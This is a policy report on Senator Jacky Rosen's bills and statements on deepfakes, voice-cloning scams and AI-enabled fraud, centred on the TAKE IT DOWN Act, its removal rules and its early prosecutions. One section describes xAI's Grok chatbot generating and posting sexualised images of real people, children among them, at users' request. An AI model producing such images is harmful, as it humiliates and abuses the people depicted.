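# Jacky Rosen's legislation and statements on deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud

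## Rosen's Senate role and her early record on scams and deepfakes, 2019 to 2023

Jacky Rosen is a Democratic US senator from Nevada. She entered the Senate on 3 January 2019, after one term in the House of Representatives, and won re-election in 2024. As a senator, she has sponsored or co-sponsored several bills on deepfakes, scams and other deceptive uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The most important is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law on intimate images published without consent, which she co-sponsored but did not lead.

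Rosen earned a psychology degree in 1979 and a two-year degree in computing and information technology in 1985, then worked as a programmer and software developer, according to the Iowa State University Catt Center's profile *Jacklyn "Jacky" Rosen*. She worked for large companies in southern Nevada before leaving the field to care for ageing parents and in-laws. Her Senate office's biography, *Meet Jacky*, calls her the only former computer programmer in the Senate. It links that background to her work on cybersecurity and science education but does not mention deepfakes, scams or AI.

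Her committee seats give her more direct influence over the subject. Her office's *Rosen Announces Subcommittee Assignments* lists seats on three committees: Commerce, Science, and Transportation; Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs; and Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. A later profile by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, adds Armed Services, Small Business and the Special Committee on Aging. She has since left some of these, and her office's *Comités del Senado* now lists Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Commerce and Small Business.

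The Commerce Committee is the most relevant to deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud because it handles bills on telephone networks, online platforms and consumer protection, including those that concern the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, said in the committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress* that its jurisdiction covers forty percent of the economy. The Homeland Security Committee was also relevant in Rosen's first years in the Senate, because the Senate sent two early deepfake bills there.

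### What a senator's name on a bill means

Every Senate bill has one sponsor, the senator who introduces and leads it. Other senators can add their names as cosponsors, and those who do so on the day the bill is introduced are called original cosponsors.

The Congressional Record, the official daily account of proceedings, distinguishes a bill's sponsor from its original and later cosponsors. In the issue for 10 January (Congressional Record, 2022), Gary Peters of Michigan introduces a bill on foreign drug and device makers "for himself and Ms. Collins", which makes Peters the sponsor and Susan Collins an original cosponsor. Later cosponsors appear under a separate heading. There Rosen joins Joe Manchin's bill on telehealth under Medicare at his request. On the same page, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire joins Rosen's bill for coins in honour of Harriet Tubman, at Rosen's request.

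Sponsors, original cosponsors and later cosponsors do very different amounts of work on a bill. A sponsor's office normally settles the text, looks for partners and negotiates changes. An original cosponsor has agreed to the text before it becomes public and may have helped write it. A senator who signs on months later endorses a finished proposal, which is a real public commitment but takes little work. Press releases tend to obscure these differences with verbs such as "joined" and "helped introduce", so the official cosponsor list is a better guide to a senator's role.

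After a bill is introduced, the Senate refers it to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text, and vote to report the bill, or send it to the full Senate. Most bills never get that far. A reported bill goes on the Senate's calendar, which is in effect a waiting list, and many stay there. The Senate can pass a bill by recorded vote or by unanimous consent, which means that no senator objects and no vote is recorded. The House must then pass the same text before it goes to the president. Because unanimous consent leaves no list of supporters, a bill's passage that way is weak evidence of what Rosen or any other senator thought of it.

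A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end lapses. To revive it, supporters must reintroduce it in the next Congress under a new number and gather cosponsors again. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, so a bill still pending in early December 2026 has about four weeks left.

### Deepfakes and voice cloning

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it convincingly shows something that did not happen. When Congress first took up the subject, the best-known tool was the generative adversarial network, a pair of AI programs that train against each other. One program produces imitations of real photographs or recordings, and the other tries to distinguish them from the originals. The first adjusts whenever the second detects an imitation, so its output becomes steadily harder to tell from the real thing.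 Many newer generators use different methods.

Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from recorded samples. The software copies the voice's pitch, accent and rhythm, and can speak whatever words its user types. Samples are easy to find because many people post videos of themselves online.

AI voice imitation can make an old scam more convincing, the urgent call from a relative in trouble. In June 2023, an Arizona woman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that criminals had used AI to imitate her daughter's voice and had nearly extorted $50,000 from her, Courthouse News reported. Such cases are a form of AI-enabled fraud, which means using AI to write, speak or impersonate in order to take money or information by deception.

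### The deepfake bills of 2019 to 2021

Rosen cosponsored one of three early Senate bills on deepfakes, the Deepfake Task Force Act of 2021. She did not sign on to a 2019 research bill by her Nevada colleague Catherine Cortez Masto, and she was not among the senators who introduced the Deepfake Report Act of 2019.

Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, introduced the Deepfake Report Act (S. 2065) on 9 July 2019 with three Democrats and three Republicans as original cosponsors. Rosen was not one of them, according to the introduction record in the U.S. Senate's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019), which cannot show whether she became a cosponsor later. The bill would have required the Department of Homeland Security to study deepfakes every year and publish the results. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wrote in *Senate Passes Peters' Bipartisan Bill to Address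 Rising Threat of Deepfakes* that the aim was to improve public understanding of the threat to national security and democratic processes; fraud was not the main concern at this stage.

The Senate took up the bill by unanimous consent and passed it on 24 October 2019, according to the Congressional Record's *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* (2019). Five days later it went to a House subcommittee on consumer protection and got no further. LegiScan's entry for the *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* marks it as dead. But Peters and Portman had the proposal added to the annual defence authorisation act for 2021, which became law, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Create Task Force at DHS*.

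Senators Catherine Cortez Masto and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, announced the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act (S. 2904) in November 2019. It directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated content and on ways to establish that information is authentic. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on the measurements and standards that detection tools would need. Cortez Masto's office named scams among the harms of deepfakes, alongside misinformation and damage to reputations, in *Cortez Masto, Moran Introduce Legislation to Combat 'Deepfakes'* (2019).

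The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* became law on 23 December 2020. LegiScan lists Moran as the only cosponsor, not Rosen. Her absence means little, because 97 other senators did not sign either, and a modest research bill with a sponsor from each party did not need many cosponsors.

Rosen cosponsored the Deepfake Task Force Act (S. 2559). Portman introduced the bill on 29 July 2021 with Peters as the only original cosponsor, so Rosen signed on later. The Lobby News' bill tracker lists her among five cosponsors, who also include Peters, Hassan and Raphael Warnock of Georgia. ProPublica also gives five cosponsors, all Democrats.

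The U.S. Senate's *Deepfake Task Force Act* (2021) would have created a temporary twelve-member task force, with four members each from the federal government, universities, and companies or nonprofit organisations. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, or their stand-ins, would have co-chaired it. Members had to be technical experts in fields such as AI, digital forensics and cryptography.

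The task force's main subject was to be digital content provenance, a verifiable history of where a file came from and how it has been changed. The maker of a genuine photograph or recording attaches a cryptographic certificate to it, which viewers can check later. Detection tools instead look for traces of forgery in the finished file, and better forgeries leave fewer traces. The task force would have examined whether a provenance standard was feasible and what obstacles it faced. It would also have had to consider how to distinguish harmless edits from deceptive ones and how the standard would affect privacy and civil liberties.

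Two provisions bear on fraud. The task force had to consult the FTC, and its plan had to recommend partnerships with industry against the infrastructure behind digital forgeries, such as fake social media accounts and bank accounts. The bill was otherwise limited to planning and, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, created no offence, gave victims no remedy and put no duty on platforms. The chairs had 120 days to appoint members, the interim report was due a year after the last appointment, and the final report was due 180 days after that. Even on schedule, the finished plan could have arrived about 22 months after the bill became law.

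The Homeland Security committee voted to report the bill on 4 August 2021, six days after its introduction. Peters did not file the written report until 24 May 2022, when the bill went onto the Senate calendar. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when the 117th Congress ended in January 2023. LegiScan lists the *Deepfake Task Force Act* as "died in chamber", though The Lobby News still incorrectly labels it "Active". The bill, a study proposal that Rosen signed onto late, was the first deepfake bill she is recorded as supporting.

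### The robocall hearing of October 2023

Rosen made her clearest early statement on scams in October 2023, at a hearing on robocalls held by the Commerce subcommittee on communications, media and broadband. Robocalls are automated calls that play a recorded or computer-generated message. Congress had tried to curb them in 2019 with the TRACED Act, which required phone companies to adopt a system for verifying caller ID numbers.

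The witnesses disagreed about how well that had gone. Josh Bercu, who runs an industry group that traces illegal calls, said scam robocalls had fallen by more than half from their peak in October 2019. Margot Saunders, a senior attorney at the National Consumer Law Center, included telemarketing and other unwanted calls in her count and found that the total had changed little since 2019, Courthouse News reported.

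Rosen began by saying, citing the FTC, that in 2022 Nevada had the third-highest rate of fraud in the country and the fifth-highest rate of identity theft. The figures came from the agency's Consumer Sentinel Network, a database of consumer complaints, and amounted to more than 44,000 reports of fraud and more than 12,500 of identity theft, according to KNPR, the public radio station in Las Vegas. These are rates of reported fraud, as Rosen's office specified in its press release, but she left out that qualification when she spoke. A state can rank high because its residents suffer more fraud or because they are more likely to report it, and many victims never do. Neither total shows how many cases involved AI.

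She then told the story of a constituent, which her office published in *During Senate Hearing, Rosen Highlights Need to Protect Nevadans from Telephone Scams*. Nathan, an Air Force veteran in Las Vegas, had written to her about a call from a "Veterans Benefit Center" that wanted him to refinance his mortgage. At one point he was getting 10 to 15 calls a day. He recognised the scam, but Rosen said that many others do not, and she called it unacceptable for scammers to target people who had served the country. Earlier that year she had backed the bipartisan GUARD VA Benefits Act, a bill to protect veterans' benefits from predatory practices.

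Rosen asked Saunders what advice she would give Nevadans, particularly seniors and veterans, whom scammers hit at disproportionate rates. Saunders replied that until someone solves the problem, people should not give a caller access to a bank account or any other money unless they are "absolutely positive" that they know the person. She said a veteran who gets a call in the name of the Veterans Administration should hang up, look up the agency's number and call it directly.

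This was useful advice of the kind Rosen had asked for, but Saunders attributed the continuing calls to phone companies, which earn money from illegal calls and have little reason to block them. She wanted the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, to be able to suspend providers that repeatedly carry scam calls, and thought this might be "a magic bullet". The published exchange with Rosen does not mention that proposal. In her remarks, Rosen called for more protection in general terms, without naming a change in the law on robocalls.

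The excerpt that her office released doesn't mention AI either. She may have raised it elsewhere in the hearing, as several colleagues did. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, the subcommittee's chairman, warned that scammers were using chatbots and generative AI to pass for real people by "mimicking voices and mannerisms". He and JD Vance of Ohio also asked how AI might help defend against scams, FedScoop reported in *Senate lawmakers identify AI as potential solution for combating robocalls, scams*. One witness, Mike Rudolph of the call-blocking company YouMail, suggested using a language model to read the anti-robocall plans that phone companies must file and reject the worthless ones. The week before, regulators had found that one company's plan was a blank sheet of paper.

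Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described the case most similar to Rosen's. A man she knew had a son deployed with the Marines, and the family did not know where he was. Scammers took the son's voice from the internet, cloned it and called to ask for money to be delivered somewhere in Texas. Two other military families in Minnesota had told her the same story, she said in the transcript published by Vote Smart.

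Klobuchar's example shows a weakness in the advice Rosen had drawn from Saunders, because a father who hears his son's voice may well be absolutely positive that he knows the caller. The second half of the advice holds up better, since a cloned voice does not help a scammer once the victim has hung up and dialled a number he already trusts, but a family that cannot reach a deployed son has no such number.

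## The TAKE IT DOWN Act, from bill to enforcement, 2024 to 2026

Eight months after the robocall hearing, Rosen put her name to a bill on non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or AI-made, that are published without that person's consent. In late 2023, reports began to emerge of high school students using "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, on pictures of their classmates. Beck writes in *The Rabbit Hole* that Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate used AI to make explicit images of her, was among the victims who testified to Congress.

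Victims already had some legal remedies. Nearly every state had a law on intimate images, though only 20 explicitly covered deepfakes in June 2024, and a 2022 federal law let victims sue whoever had published an image. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and victims often do not know whom to sue. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Leads Colleagues in Unveiling Landmark Bill to Protect Victims* gives these gaps as the backers' reasons for creating a federal crime and requiring websites to remove the images.

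### From introduction to signature

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, introduced the bill on 18 June 2024, with Amy Klobuchar as the lead Democrat. Rosen was one of twelve original cosponsors, who also included Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut and the Republicans Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia. In the House, Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, led the companion bill.

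In a statement that day, Rosen said that as AI spreads, "we must prevent it from being used to produce non-consensual intimate images". She described the bill as a way to make publicising such images a crime, protect victims and hold platforms accountable. Her call to prevent their production went further than the bill, which punishes people who publish the images or threaten to, but not people who only make them.

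The Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously. Beck reported that Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, then briefly slowed it because he thought some of its language was vague and its criminal penalties might be too broad. He gave way under public pressure and had become a cosponsor by December 2024, when the full Senate also passed the bill unanimously. By then the sponsors had changed how they described the test for a fake. In June, an image had to appear "to realistically depict an individual". In the Senate Commerce Committee's later *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI 'Revenge Porn'*, it had to be "indistinguishable from an authentic image", which is harder for prosecutors to prove.

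The House did not vote before the Congress ended, so the bill lapsed. Cruz reintroduced it as S. 146 on 16 January 2025, and the House companion followed on 22 January, according to the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes*. Rosen joined on or close to 16 January, since the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz, Klobuchar, Reps. Salazar, Dean Continue Fight* already lists her as a cosponsor. Cortez Masto is not on that list, but the committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'* shows that she had signed by the time the Senate voted.

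The Senate moved quickly the second time. On 13 February 2025, at the request of Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, it took the bill out of committee and passed it by unanimous consent, according to the Congressional Record. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. His wife, Melania Trump, had made the bill one of her priorities.

Rosen responded to the House vote the next day, in her office's *Bipartisan Bill Rosen Helped Introduce to Combat Explicit Deepfakes Passes Congress* (2025). She said the law was needed because victims of online abuse had too little protection, which put "far too many people at risk," because offenders had to be stopped, and because social media sites should be accountable for what they host. "Helped introduce" is a fair description, since she was an original cosponsor in 2024.

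### The criminal offences

The Act has two main parts. The first creates federal crimes for publishing intimate images and took effect at once. The second requires websites and apps to remove the images on request, and gave them a year to prepare.

Its term for a sexual deepfake is "digital forgery". Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an image or video must meet three conditions to count as one:

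- It is an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, appears with it.
- Someone made it with software, AI or other technology, or altered a real image to produce it.
- A reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell it from a real image of that person.

An obvious cartoon therefore falls outside the definition. So does a cloned voice, because the Act covers only visual material.

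For an image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. They must also show that what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern and that the victim had not voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. If the image is a digital forgery, they must prove that the victim did not consent to publication. If it is real, they must instead prove that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the victim expected privacy when it was taken or obtained. Agreeing to pose for a picture, or sending it to a partner, does not count as consent to its publication.

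For images of minors, prosecutors need to show only that the defendant knowingly published the image and intended either to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire.

Threats are crimes too if their purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. This is where the Act comes closest to fraud: a criminal who demands money from a stranger and threatens to post a fake nude of her can go to prison even if he never posts it. The maximum prison terms are:

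| Offence | Adult in the image | Minor in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Publishing a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

A judge can add a fine, and must order anyone convicted of publishing to compensate the victim and forfeit any proceeds and equipment used.

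The exceptions protect lawful police and intelligence work. They also protect people who share an image reasonably and in good faith, for example to report it to the police, use it in court, give medical treatment or get help after receiving an unsolicited image. People may also publish images of themselves. Child sexual abuse material is outside these offences because other federal laws already cover it.

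### The removal process

A "covered platform" is a website, online service or app that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for content from its users. Sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images as part of their business also count, whoever supplies the content. The definition excludes internet access providers, email, and sites such as online newspapers that choose most of their own content and offer comments only as a secondary feature.

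Every covered platform had to set up a removal process by 19 May 2026 and explain it in plain language where users can easily find it. A victim, or someone acting for her, must make the request in writing. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image was published without consent, with any relevant facts.

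Suppose a nurse in Reno finds an AI-made nude of herself on a photo-sharing app. At 6 pm on Friday 5 June 2026, she submits the app's form with a link to the post, her electronic signature, her email address and a short statement that the picture is fake and that she never agreed to its publication. The company must remove the post as soon as possible and within 48 hours, including weekends, so by 6 pm on Sunday 7 June at the latest. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. If another user has made a new fake from the same photograph, she will need to send another request, because the new fake is not an identical copy. If she had forgotten to sign the form, her request would have been invalid and the 48 hours would not have started.

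The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims can report a platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov if it misses the removal deadline. The Act does not let victims sue the platform. The FTC enforces the removal rules using its existing powers against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Act extends its authority to nonprofit organisations, which it normally cannot regulate.

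The Act's criminal provisions refer separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but its removal provisions mention only intimate visual depictions. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that a judge could therefore conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes. It also points out that the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, which is a good reason to reject that reading. That reading would also defeat much of the purpose that Rosen and the other backers stated.

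### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism concerns the removal rules. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that non-consensual intimate imagery is a serious harm, but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". A platform risks a fine if it wrongly leaves an image up, but is protected from legal claims if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Because it has 48 hours to decide, deleting the image is the safer choice.

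The sponsors replied that they had tailored the bill narrowly to avoid chilling lawful speech, and pointed to its requirement of knowing publication and its "reasonable person" test for fakes. This is a good defence of the criminal offences but a much weaker one of the removal rules, which lack the offences' exceptions for matters of public concern and for images that someone voluntarily exposed in public. Someone could still request the removal of a news photograph whose publication could never lead to a conviction.

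Critics also expect false notices. Someone could falsely claim to be the person in a lawful image, or falsely deny having consented, and the Act sets no penalty for doing so. Supporters can point out that a notice must contain a signature, contact details and supporting facts, and that platforms get legal protection only when unlawful publication is apparent from the circumstances. These rules should discourage careless requests, but someone determined to lie can still meet the notice requirements.

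The Act gives users no right to appeal when a platform removes their post. The best defense of this is that a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake, while nobody can recall an intimate image once strangers have copied it. That justifies removing the image first, but it does not explain why Congress gave users no way to challenge the decision afterwards. Platforms may still offer their own appeals.

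The Act is hard to apply to end-to-end encrypted messages because only the sender and recipient can read them, so the company cannot check a complaint or search for copies. Email is exempt, but private messaging has no specific exemption, and critics fear that the law will push companies to weaken encryption. Supporters can answer that the Act requires only reasonable compliance and covers only services that mainly provide a forum for users' content. The Act also applies to images that someone has "published", a word it does not define. The Congressional Research Service noted that a court might decide that a message to one person is not publication. However, at least one federal court has treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing under another law.

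Finally, the FTC could enforce the law selectively, pursuing platforms that an administration dislikes and sparing those it favors. The agency's required procedures and a company's right to defend itself in court protect platforms from unfair cases, but they do not help victims whose complaints the agency ignores, and those victims cannot bring their own cases to enforce the law.

Courts may have to settle some of these disputes. The highest courts of six states have upheld state laws against publishing intimate images, so the federal offences have a reasonable chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. Those state laws mostly lack removal rules like the Act's. Platforms may also invoke Section 230, the law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post, because Congress did not specify how it interacts with the Act.

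### Prosecutions since 2025

James Strahler, a 37-year-old Ohio man, became the first person convicted under the Act when he pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and had sent one woman's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father. He also made sexual images using the faces of local boys. His phone had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*.

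A federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in September, Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Most of that sentence cannot come from the new law, because his count of publishing digital forgeries of an adult carried at most two years. He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. His plea left the definition of a forgery untested. One victim thought the images looked glossy and mismatched, Beck reported, and a defendant at trial could use such evidence to argue that a reasonable person would have recognized them as fake.

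Two cases based solely on the Act followed in May 2026. Federal prosecutors in New York charged Cornelius Shannon, 51, over at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, and Arturo Hernandez, 20, over about 113 albums showing about 50. The alleged victims include actresses, singers and political figures and, in Hernandez's case, private individuals. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*.

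In June the government used the Act to seize CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian authorities had alerted U.S. authorities to the sites, and French police arrested a man in Nice on suspicion of helping to run them.

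These are all large or extreme cases. Strahler kept going after an arrest and a protection order, and the New York defendants allegedly posted to audiences in the millions. Beck doubts that the Act will work as well against a single fake made by a classmate or former boyfriend, which is much closer to what happened to Elliston Berry. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts warned that such crimes are becoming harder to prosecute.

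### The FTC and the platforms

Shortly before the May 2026 deadline, the FTC sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. When the rules took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a site for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or give users no way to make one. In guidance for businesses, the FTC (2026) suggested giving each request a tracking number and keeping victims informed of its progress.

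The agency then warned 12 "nudify" websites to comply or face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026). If every missed request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 of them could owe about $53 million. The FTC said in the warning letter that the sites offered no removal process, but added that it had not formally determined that they had broken the law. The choice of recipients suggests that the agency thinks the removal rules cover deepfakes.

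Through September 2026, the FTC was known to have sent letters, issued guidance and set up the complaint site, but not to have filed any lawsuits. Its warnings suggest poor compliance among "nudify" sites but are little evidence about the large platforms. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and TikTok had all supported the bill, so they probably set up a process for handling requests, but their support doesn't establish that they answer every request on time. The fear of selective enforcement is also hard to judge so far, because "nudify" sites are an easy target for any administration.

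### The Grok images

The law's limits became clear in early 2026, when users flooded X with sexualised images of real people made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In November 2025, X had added an AI editing feature that let users alter pictures in the comments beneath a post. xAI restricted the feature after the flood of images, according to the Daily Citizen, a news site run by the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family. In January 2026 a group of senators wrote to platforms about sexualised deepfakes, but Rosen is not listed as a signer of the letter.

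The Act was already in force against individuals, so a user who knowingly published a realistic fake nude could be prosecuted. But it gave many victims little help. The removal deadline was still four months away, so X had no duty under the Act to act within 48 hours. The Act also covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, while many Grok images put people, including children, in bathing suits, which can be humiliating without meeting the Act's definition.

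It is less clear whether xAI itself could be liable when its chatbot posts an image at a user's request. Section 230 does not protect companies from federal criminal charges, but prosecutors would have to prove that xAI "knowingly" published the image, which is difficult when software produces and posts it automatically.

The rules that took effect in May give victims of explicit Grok images the right to have them removed, but only after publication. Rosen said in June 2024 that she aimed to stop companies from offering tools that make such images, but the Act doesn't do that. Minnesota tried to do so by banning "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), a critic of both Musk and the apps, thinks xAI has a good case because the ban is far too broad.

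## Bills on AI scams and election deepfakes, 2023 to 2026

On 24 July 2025, two months after the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law, Rosen's Nevada colleague Catherine Cortez Masto introduced the Stop the Scammers Act (S. 2429). The U.S. Senate's *Stop the Scammers Act* (2025) lists Rosen as one of 22 original cosponsors. The bill would raise the funding limit of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices how financial companies treat customers, and let the agency pay whistleblowers.

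### The Stop the Scammers Act

The CFPB is funded by the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on yearly votes in Congress. In July 2025, Republicans used their tax and spending law to lower the cap on that funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating budget. The bill would restore the 12 percent cap. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office described the 2025 change as cutting the bureau's funding nearly in half (*Following Passage Of Republican Tax Bill, Gillibrand Fights To Protect Consumers*, 2025). A higher cap would not guarantee more spending, because the bureau's director decides how much to request.

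The bill would also reward whistleblowers who give the bureau original information about violations of consumer finance law. In cases where the bureau wins more than $1 million in penalties, refunds and other relief, whistleblowers would share between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties. An employee who revealed that a payment company had hidden fraud complaints would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million if the bureau fined the company $5 million.

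Refunds to customers would not increase the award. In a case with $2 million in refunds and $300,000 in penalties, 10 percent of the penalties would be $30,000, so a lone whistleblower would get the bill's minimum of $50,000. The bureau would pay awards from the penalty fund it also uses to compensate victims. People who planned the wrongdoing could not claim an award.

In her office's *Rosen Helps Introduce Bill to Protect Nevadans from Scams*, Rosen said that Nevadans too often fall victim to online scams and that the CFPB "has played a key role in protecting families from being ripped off". She wanted to restore the funding Republicans had cut. Neither her statement nor the bill mentions AI, and the bill mentions scams only in its title. It changes the bureau's budget and sources of information, but not the definition of fraud. It could help with AI-enabled fraud when a bank or payment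 company breaks the law, but the CFPB has no general power over the criminals who make scam calls.

By March 2026 the bill had 26 cosponsors, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. All were Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them. The Senate referred the bill to its Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Stop the Scammers Act* listed no further action as of June 2026. The bill would undo part of the Republicans' own law, and no Republican senator has backed it. Because Republicans control the Senate, it has very little chance of passing before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

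### Four bills on AI fraud

Four other Senate bills, each led by a Republican and a Democrat, deal directly with AI-enabled fraud. No available record shows Rosen as a cosponsor of any of them. The Congressional Record Index's *ROSEN, JACKY (a Senator from Nevada)* (2025) lists the bills connected with her that year, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the Stop the Scammers Act, but none of the three AI fraud bills introduced by then. PolicyRisk, a bill tracker, has more recent cosponsor lists for three of the four.

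| Bill | Introduced | Sponsor and original cosponsor | Rosen a cosponsor? | Cosponsor record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act (S. 2117) | 18 June 2025 | Jon Husted (R-Ohio), Raphael Warnock (D-Georgia) | Not by the end of 2025 | Congressional Record Index |
| QUIET Act (S. 3354) | 4 December 2025 | John Curtis (R-Utah), Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) | Not by April 2026 | PolicyRisk |
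| AI Scam Prevention Act (S. 3495) | 16 December 2025 | Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota), Shelley Moore Capito (R-West Virginia) | Not by May 2026 | PolicyRisk |
| AI Fraud Accountability Act (S. 3982) | 4 March 2026 | Tim Sheehy (R-Montana), Lisa Blunt Rochester (D-Delaware) | Not by August 2026 | PolicyRisk |

The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act is before the Banking Committee, and the other three bills are before the Commerce Committee, on which Rosen sits. The QUIET Act and the AI Scam Prevention Act were still in committee in June 2026, according to Congress Docket and WTFVote's *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*. The AI Fraud Accountability Act was still in committee in July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3982*, and so was Husted's Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act. The Office of Senator Jon Husted's *Legislative Record*, which runs to late October, shows no later action on his bill.

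The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would create a task force of financial regulators, led by the Treasury secretary. The task force would have a year to advise Congress on how banks could use AI to prevent fraud, how consumers could protect themselves and what laws might help, according to CyberScoop's *Financial deepfake scams targeted in bipartisan Senate bill*. Like the Deepfake Task Force Act, the bill would produce only recommendations.

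The U.S. Senate's *QUIET Act* (2025) would require anyone who uses AI to imitate a human in a robocall or automated text to disclose it at the start. It would also double the maximum fines under robocall law when the caller uses AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. The bill exempts equipment that needs substantial human effort to place a call, but the exemption does not cover artificial voices, so a scammer who dials one number by hand and plays a cloned voice would still be making a robocall.

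The *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would ban copying anyone's voice or image with intent to defraud, and the FTC would enforce the ban. The ban would also cover anyone who gives a scammer substantial help and knows, or should know, about the scam. The bill would require callers to disclose AI that imitates a human and would extend telemarketing law to text messages and video calls.

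The U.S. Senate's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) would make it a federal crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to pose as someone through a "digital impersonation" in order to take money or anything else of value. The bill uses almost the same "reasonable person" test as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but it covers voices as well as images, and invented people as well as real ones. The FTC could also bring civil cases.

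### A grandson's voice on the phone

Suppose a scammer clones a man's voice from a video he posted online and calls his grandmother, a retired bus driver in Las Vegas. As the scammer types the words, she hears her grandson crying and saying that he has crashed a car and needs $5,000 for bail by the evening. She sends the money by bank transfer. Real cases are very similar. At a Senate Aging Committee hearing in July 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of California described how scammers cloned her daughter's voice during a five-and-a-half-hour ordeal, according to IANS's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026).

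A caller who uses an AI-generated voice in a scheme to get money by deception is already committing wire fraud, a federal crime that covers such schemes over a phone line or the internet and carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that he used AI. He is probably also breaking robocall law, because the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices, which callers generally cannot use without consent.

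The FTC has weaker powers over the impersonation of individuals. In 2024 it banned the impersonation of government bodies and businesses. That November, at a hearing of the Commerce subcommittee he chaired, John Hickenlooper of Colorado said the FTC was considering whether to protect individuals too, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams* (2025). Rosen did not sit on that subcommittee, and the committee did not list her as present. When Senator Shelley Moore Capito and Klobuchar introduced their bill, Capito's office still described the ban as covering government and business officials.

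Under that ban, a caller who posed as a police officer collecting bail would break the FTC's rule, but one who posed only as the grandson would not. The agency could treat the second call as an ordinary deceptive practice, but a rule violation is more useful because it lets the agency seek fines for a first offence.

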